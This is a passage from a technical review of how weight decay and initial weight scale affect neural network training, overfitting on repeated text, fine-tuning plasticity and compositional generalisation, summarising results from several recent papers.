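D'Angelo and colleagues also tested the penalty on image classifiers, which do fit their training data. They trained ResNet-18 networks with the same λ but different learning rates, then lowered all the learning rates to the same small value. The networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and hence the same penalised loss, but those that started with a large learning rate had lower test error. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the best results came from combinations of learning rate η and λ whose product was about 0.005.

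In D'Angelo and colleagues' explanation, weight decay limits the growth of the outputs, which keeps the cross-entropy loss above zero and the gradients from small batches noisy. They conjecture that this noise acts like a penalty on the squared gradient of the output, which measures how sensitive the output is to the weights.

In the product model with x = 1, that squared gradient is a² + b², which is the squared weight norm. In a normalised layer, the squared gradient falls as the weight norm rises, because larger weights make the output less sensitive to changes in them. The conjecture therefore still implies that training is biased, but not toward small norms.

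A second claim about optimisation is that weight decay stabilises training. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, examined this claim through sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. In a valley with curvature S, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηS, so the steps diverge if S exceeds 2/η. Sharpness usually rises during training and then hovers near this limit.

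Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in every small image network tested. In convolutional networks, it also damped the oscillations near the stability limit. In fully connected ReLU networks with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the sharpness settled at about 80, well below the 99.98 that the usual calculation predicts. The loss still went up and down from step to step, so these networks had not moved into a stable region despite their lower sharpness. These experiments support the idea that weight decay changes the path of training, but they used full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 photographs, which is very different from pretraining a language model.

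### Repeating a small body of text

The single-pass experiments don't cover training on the same text several times. Developers increasingly do this because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. Overfitting becomes a problem for language models too when text is repeated.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual λ = 0.1, too many passes made validation loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and passes together:

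| Weights | Passes | Learning rate η | Best λ | ηλ | Loss on fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 0.0024 | 3.78 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 0.0048 | 3.60 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.0032 | 3.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.0032 | 3.47 |

Loss now fell steadily with size, close to the curve 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of weights in billions. The best λ rose fourfold across the table, but part of that rise only offset the larger models' lower learning rate η, so ηλ at most doubled. It was still 8 to 32 times what λ = 0.1 would give at the same learning rates.

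Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of repetition. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights for up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their formula, the loss is what the model would reach if every token were new, plus

P × R × N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of weights, U the number of unique tokens and P the overfitting coefficient. For 350 million weights, 250 million tokens and six passes, the factor multiplying P is 5 × 1.4 = 7. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, and P kept falling up to λ = 3.0, the strongest decay they tried.

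However, strong decay raised the loss after a single pass. Their formula predicts that with 250 million unique tokens, λ = 1.0 starts to outperform λ = 0.1 at a training budget of about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At roughly three times that budget, the recommended model for λ = 1.0 reached a perplexity of 20.3, against 23.1 for λ = 0.1. The formula gave a different model size and number of passes for each setting, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

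Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed when they changed λ, so the effective learning rate changed too. Kim and colleagues tuned both the learning rate and λ and still needed strong decay, so a better constant learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A run on repeated text without decay, but with η/‖w‖ matched at every step, would be a more direct test of D'Angelo and colleagues' view.

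*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) extends these results to models trained on only 100 million unique tokens. For a model with 257 million weights, tuning in the manner of Kim and colleagues reduced validation loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Xu and colleagues also trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens. Carrying over the stronger weight decay reduced their loss from 3.60 to 3.48. This second comparison is a cleaner test of weight decay because the other settings stayed the same.

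Masking helped ordinary models too. Xu and colleagues added a second loss term for predicting the next token from partly masked text, which lowered the loss of a strongly regularised model with 1.4 billion weights from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Strong weight decay had therefore left some overfitting that another regulariser could remove.

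Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (July 2026) estimated how much new text repeated tokens are worth in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, after searching over learning rates and over λ from 0.1 to 1.6. For a model with 600 million weights and 20 tokens per weight, their fitted formula implies that endless repetition is worth at most about four times the original text in new tokens. At 140 tokens per weight, the limit is less than twice the original text. Larger models also gain less from repetition.

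In Qin and colleagues' formula, repeating data can stop helping but can't raise the loss, whereas in Lovelace and colleagues' formula it can. Weight decay tuning probably accounts for much of the difference. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula separately at fixed values of λ, while Qin and colleagues could choose stronger decay where a model would otherwise have overfitted.

### Weight decay before fine-tuning

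Developers rarely use a pretrained model as it is. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for particular tasks. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, asked which λ in pretraining gives the best model after fine-tuning. They call a model's ability to learn from further training its plasticity. The last column below averages over six tasks that require written-out reasoning:

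| Model | Tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 and 1 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best weight decay λ falls as the number of training tokens per weight rises, whether judged by pretraining loss or by performance after fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per weight, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.706, but the model trained with λ = 1.0 did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues tried only a few values of λ at this ratio. Commercial models are often trained on far more tokens per weight, so their best λ could be lower still.

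They looked for causes inside the models. Stronger decay narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, and made a text's topic or sentiment easier for a linear classifier to read from the model's internal activity. The third possible cause was low-rank attention, which Kobayashi and colleagues had attributed to weight decay. At the default λ = 0.1, the attention products were nearly full rank. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank.

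### Less overfitting without simpler functions

These studies measure validation loss, the gap between validation and training loss, and performance on later tasks. Better results on these measures mean less overfitting, but not necessarily a simpler function. Han and colleagues' closest measure of simplicity is rank, which describes the weights rather than the function.

Weight decay could reduce overfitting by fading the effect of older updates. Han and colleagues cite a result by Wang and Aitchison that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. At η = 0.001, that is 10,000 steps for λ = 0.1 and about 300 for λ = 3.2. Almost every batch reinforces a pattern that occurs throughout the text, but only one batch per pass through the data reinforces a detail of a single document. Strong decay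 would therefore weaken the detail more, whether or not the common pattern has a short description.

Kim and colleagues' experiments with ensembles also make simplicity a less natural explanation. They separately trained several models with 300 million weights each and averaged their outputs. As the number of models grows, the estimated loss approaches 3.34, below the 3.43 they predict for a single model of unlimited size. Giving each member less weight decay and more passes over the data lowered that limit to 3.27. The members of the best ensemble were thus more overfitted than the best single model, and averaging cancelled some of their errors.

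An ensemble does not necessarily compute a more complicated function than its members do. Kim and colleagues trained one model with 300 million weights to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, so much of what the ensemble had learned could fit into a single network of ordinary size. Testing whether strong weight decay produces simpler functions would require measuring the functions themselves, for example by the compressed size that DeMoss and colleagues tracked during grokking.

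### Composing rules or copying a pair

Small synthetic tasks make it easier to tell which function a transformer has learned. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave transformers sequences containing a number from 20 to 99 followed by two instruction symbols, with irrelevant numbers around them. The symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 stood for +5, +1, −2 and −8, and the transformer had to apply both operations to the number. For example, 50 followed by 1 and 2 gives 56.

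Of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, 14 appeared in training with correct answers. The pair (3, 4) should subtract 10, but Zhang and colleagues labelled it as subtracting 6. They left the reverse pair, (4, 3), out of training and used it as the test. A network that had learned each symbol's separate instruction would subtract 10, while one that treated (4, 3) like (3, 4) would subtract 6. The researchers counted how often each answer appeared.

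Networks with small initial weights tended to subtract 10, and those with larger ones tended to subtract 6. With still larger weights, deep networks often failed even on their training pairs. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues trained at nine learning rates, kept the highest score for each of the two answers, and averaged over three random seeds. The results therefore indicate what each initial scale can produce at a favourable learning rate, not what it typically produces.

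Zhang and colleagues call the first solution reasoning and the second memorising, but the second label is debatable. Additions give the same result in either order, so the rule that symbol order does not matter holds for every pair in the training data. A network that subtracts 6 has applied that rule without exception, whereas one that subtracts 10 has to store (3, 4) as a special case. By a simple count, however, the composing solution is shorter, because it needs four instructions and one exception, while the memorising solution needs a separate result for each of ten unordered pairs. In the networks that composed, the weights also pointed in a few shared directions, as they do after early alignment.

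*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) independently tests a version of the task in which order matters. Each of eight symbols stood for a random reordering of 16 items, and the transformer had to combine pairs of symbols it had not seen together. Without weight decay, it got only 13–17% of these right at every initial scale. The best average, 90%, came at an initial scale of α = 0.8 and weight decay of λ = 0.001. Runs with weight decay were less reliable at small initial scales. All 12 runs at α = 1.1 scored at least 84%, but only 8 of 12 at α = 0.5 scored above 50%.

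The timing of weight decay also mattered. Ali applied it during only a quarter of a 20,000-step run. This worked about as well as constant decay in the middle of training, but failed in the first or last quarter. However, delaying an early window by 100 steps raised average accuracy from 15% to 61%. With the update as Ali writes it, decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 6% over a whole run, so erasing the initial weights, as in the three-weight model, can hardly explain such a large effect.

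The pattern did not hold for modular arithmetic, where a well-chosen constant λ worked better than decay in a window. It also failed on SCAN, a test of following new combinations of commands, where no schedule led to the compositional solution. The effect of decay also depends on the type of reasoning. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 sped up the learning of analogies, while a value of 1 prevented it, although the same networks still learned to compose relations.

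### From small tasks to pretraining

Hang, Yao and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025). They draw the weights of a layer with d inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ). The standard scale, α = 1, corresponds to γ = 0.5. Setting γ = 1 gives α = 1/√d, so the initial weights shrink relative to the standard scale as the network gets wider.

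The main comparison changes the initial scale and weight decay together, from γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 in the baseline to γ = 1 and λ = 1. After fine-tuning, a model with 0.9 billion weights, trained on 600 billion tokens, scored 4.6 points higher than the baseline on average across 15 benchmarks, and 19.4 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model with 2.4 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens, gained 3.4 points on average and 11.0 on GSM8K.

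Before fine-tuning, the gains averaged only 0.9 points for the smaller model and 3.1 for the larger. Much of the smaller model's advantage therefore appeared during fine-tuning, which fits the weight decay effect that Han and colleagues found.

The larger model also provides little evidence about small initialisation, because most of the change was in weight decay. Training it with γ = 1 produced loss spikes, so Hang and colleagues used γ = 0.58 and added normalisation layers. At the model's width of about 3,200, that exponent only halves the standard initial scale, while λ was ten times the baseline.

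They did vary the two settings separately in models with 180 million weights. These are the average benchmark scores, with the exponents converted to approximate values of α:

| λ | α ≈ 17 | α ≈ 4 | α = 1 | α ≈ 0.12 | α ≈ 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

With weight decay at λ = 1, varying the initial scale over a roughly 600-fold range changed the score by only 0.6 points, and all the models ended with similarly small norms. Das and colleagues also found that strong decay removed the dependence on the initial scale α in image classifiers. At λ = 0.1, starting below the standard scale improved the score by at most half a point. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 at the standard scale added 3.3 points.

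Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, then studied initial scale more directly in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*. They found that raising γ from 0.5 to 1 reduced validation loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion weights, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. They attribute the smaller benefit in the larger model to two features of standard transformers.

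The normalisation layer divides its input by √(v + ε), where v is the input's mean square and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At a width of 2,048, an input with the small initial scale has v of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, far below the usual ε of 10⁻⁵, so the layer's output is only about 15% of its intended size. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² reduced the loss of the 1.5-billion-weight model by about 0.038 with the small initial scale and by 0.001 with the standard one.

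The other is the attention sink, a tendency of attention heads to focus on the first token regardless of its content, which small starts made stronger. Adding gates that can turn down each head's output reduced the loss by a further 0.047 with the small start, compared with 0.004 with the standard one. Hang and colleagues estimate that, with both changes, the small start helps as much as adding about 79% more weights. It raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 22.5 to 25.0.

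They describe the benefit as better reasoning, but factual recall improved almost as much. Scores rose by 4.9 points on GSM8K, which tests mathematical reasoning, and by 4.2 on TriviaQA, which mainly tests recall. This would be unexpected if small initial weights simply favoured learning rules over memorising.

With the small initialisation, the stable rank of the weight matrices fell steeply and then climbed, much as one would expect if training added components to a simple start. With the standard initialisation, it declined slowly from a high value. The early fall is unsurprising given how quickly Adam can change small weights. With γ = 1 and a width of 2,048, a typical initial weight is about 0.0005, and Adam at the peak learning rate of 0.0002 can move a weight that far in two or three steps. Moving a typical weight at the standard scale by its own size would take about 110 steps. When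 the initialisation is small, the first updates therefore largely determine the matrices, as in the leaky ReLU networks that Frei and colleagues studied.

### Conflicts with scaling rules

An initialisation scale that shrinks with width appears to conflict with maximal update parametrisation (μP), a set of rules for choosing initial weights and learning rates at each width. The rules are designed to keep the size of a network's activations, and how much they change per training step, the same at every width, so that developers can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and use it for a wide one.

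If a hidden layer receives d normalised inputs of size about 1, weights at the standard scale of 1/√d give outputs of size about 1. With γ = 1, the weights have size 1/d and the outputs about 1/√d, which is 0.022 at a width of 2,048 and 0.011 at 8,192. Because the outputs shrink as width grows, this initialisation violates μP's condition at the start of training.

Hang and colleagues (2026) instead keep the size of the layers' combined updates relative to the embedding constant as width changes. Each transformer layer adds an update to a running total that begins with the input's embedding, the vector that represents a token. Assuming a fixed number of layers and a negligible ε, they calculate that the combined updates are about d^(1−γ) times as large as the embedding at initialisation, so the two are comparable at any width when γ = 1. In their experiments, the loss improved as γ rose to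 1 and worsened beyond it.

μP lowers Adam's learning rate for hidden layers as width grows. In the usual form of AdamW, this also weakens weight decay, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. Saether and colleagues cite work in which μP's assumptions failed early in training. In that work, independent weight decay, whose strength does not depend on the learning rate, then kept the updates at a suitable size and allowed learning rates to transfer between widths.

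The formula for normalised layers suggests why. Once the weight norm has settled, each step rotates the weights by an angle of √(2ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. If a model becomes four times as wide and η falls to a quarter, the angle halves if λ stays fixed, but stays the same if λ quadruples to keep ηλ fixed.
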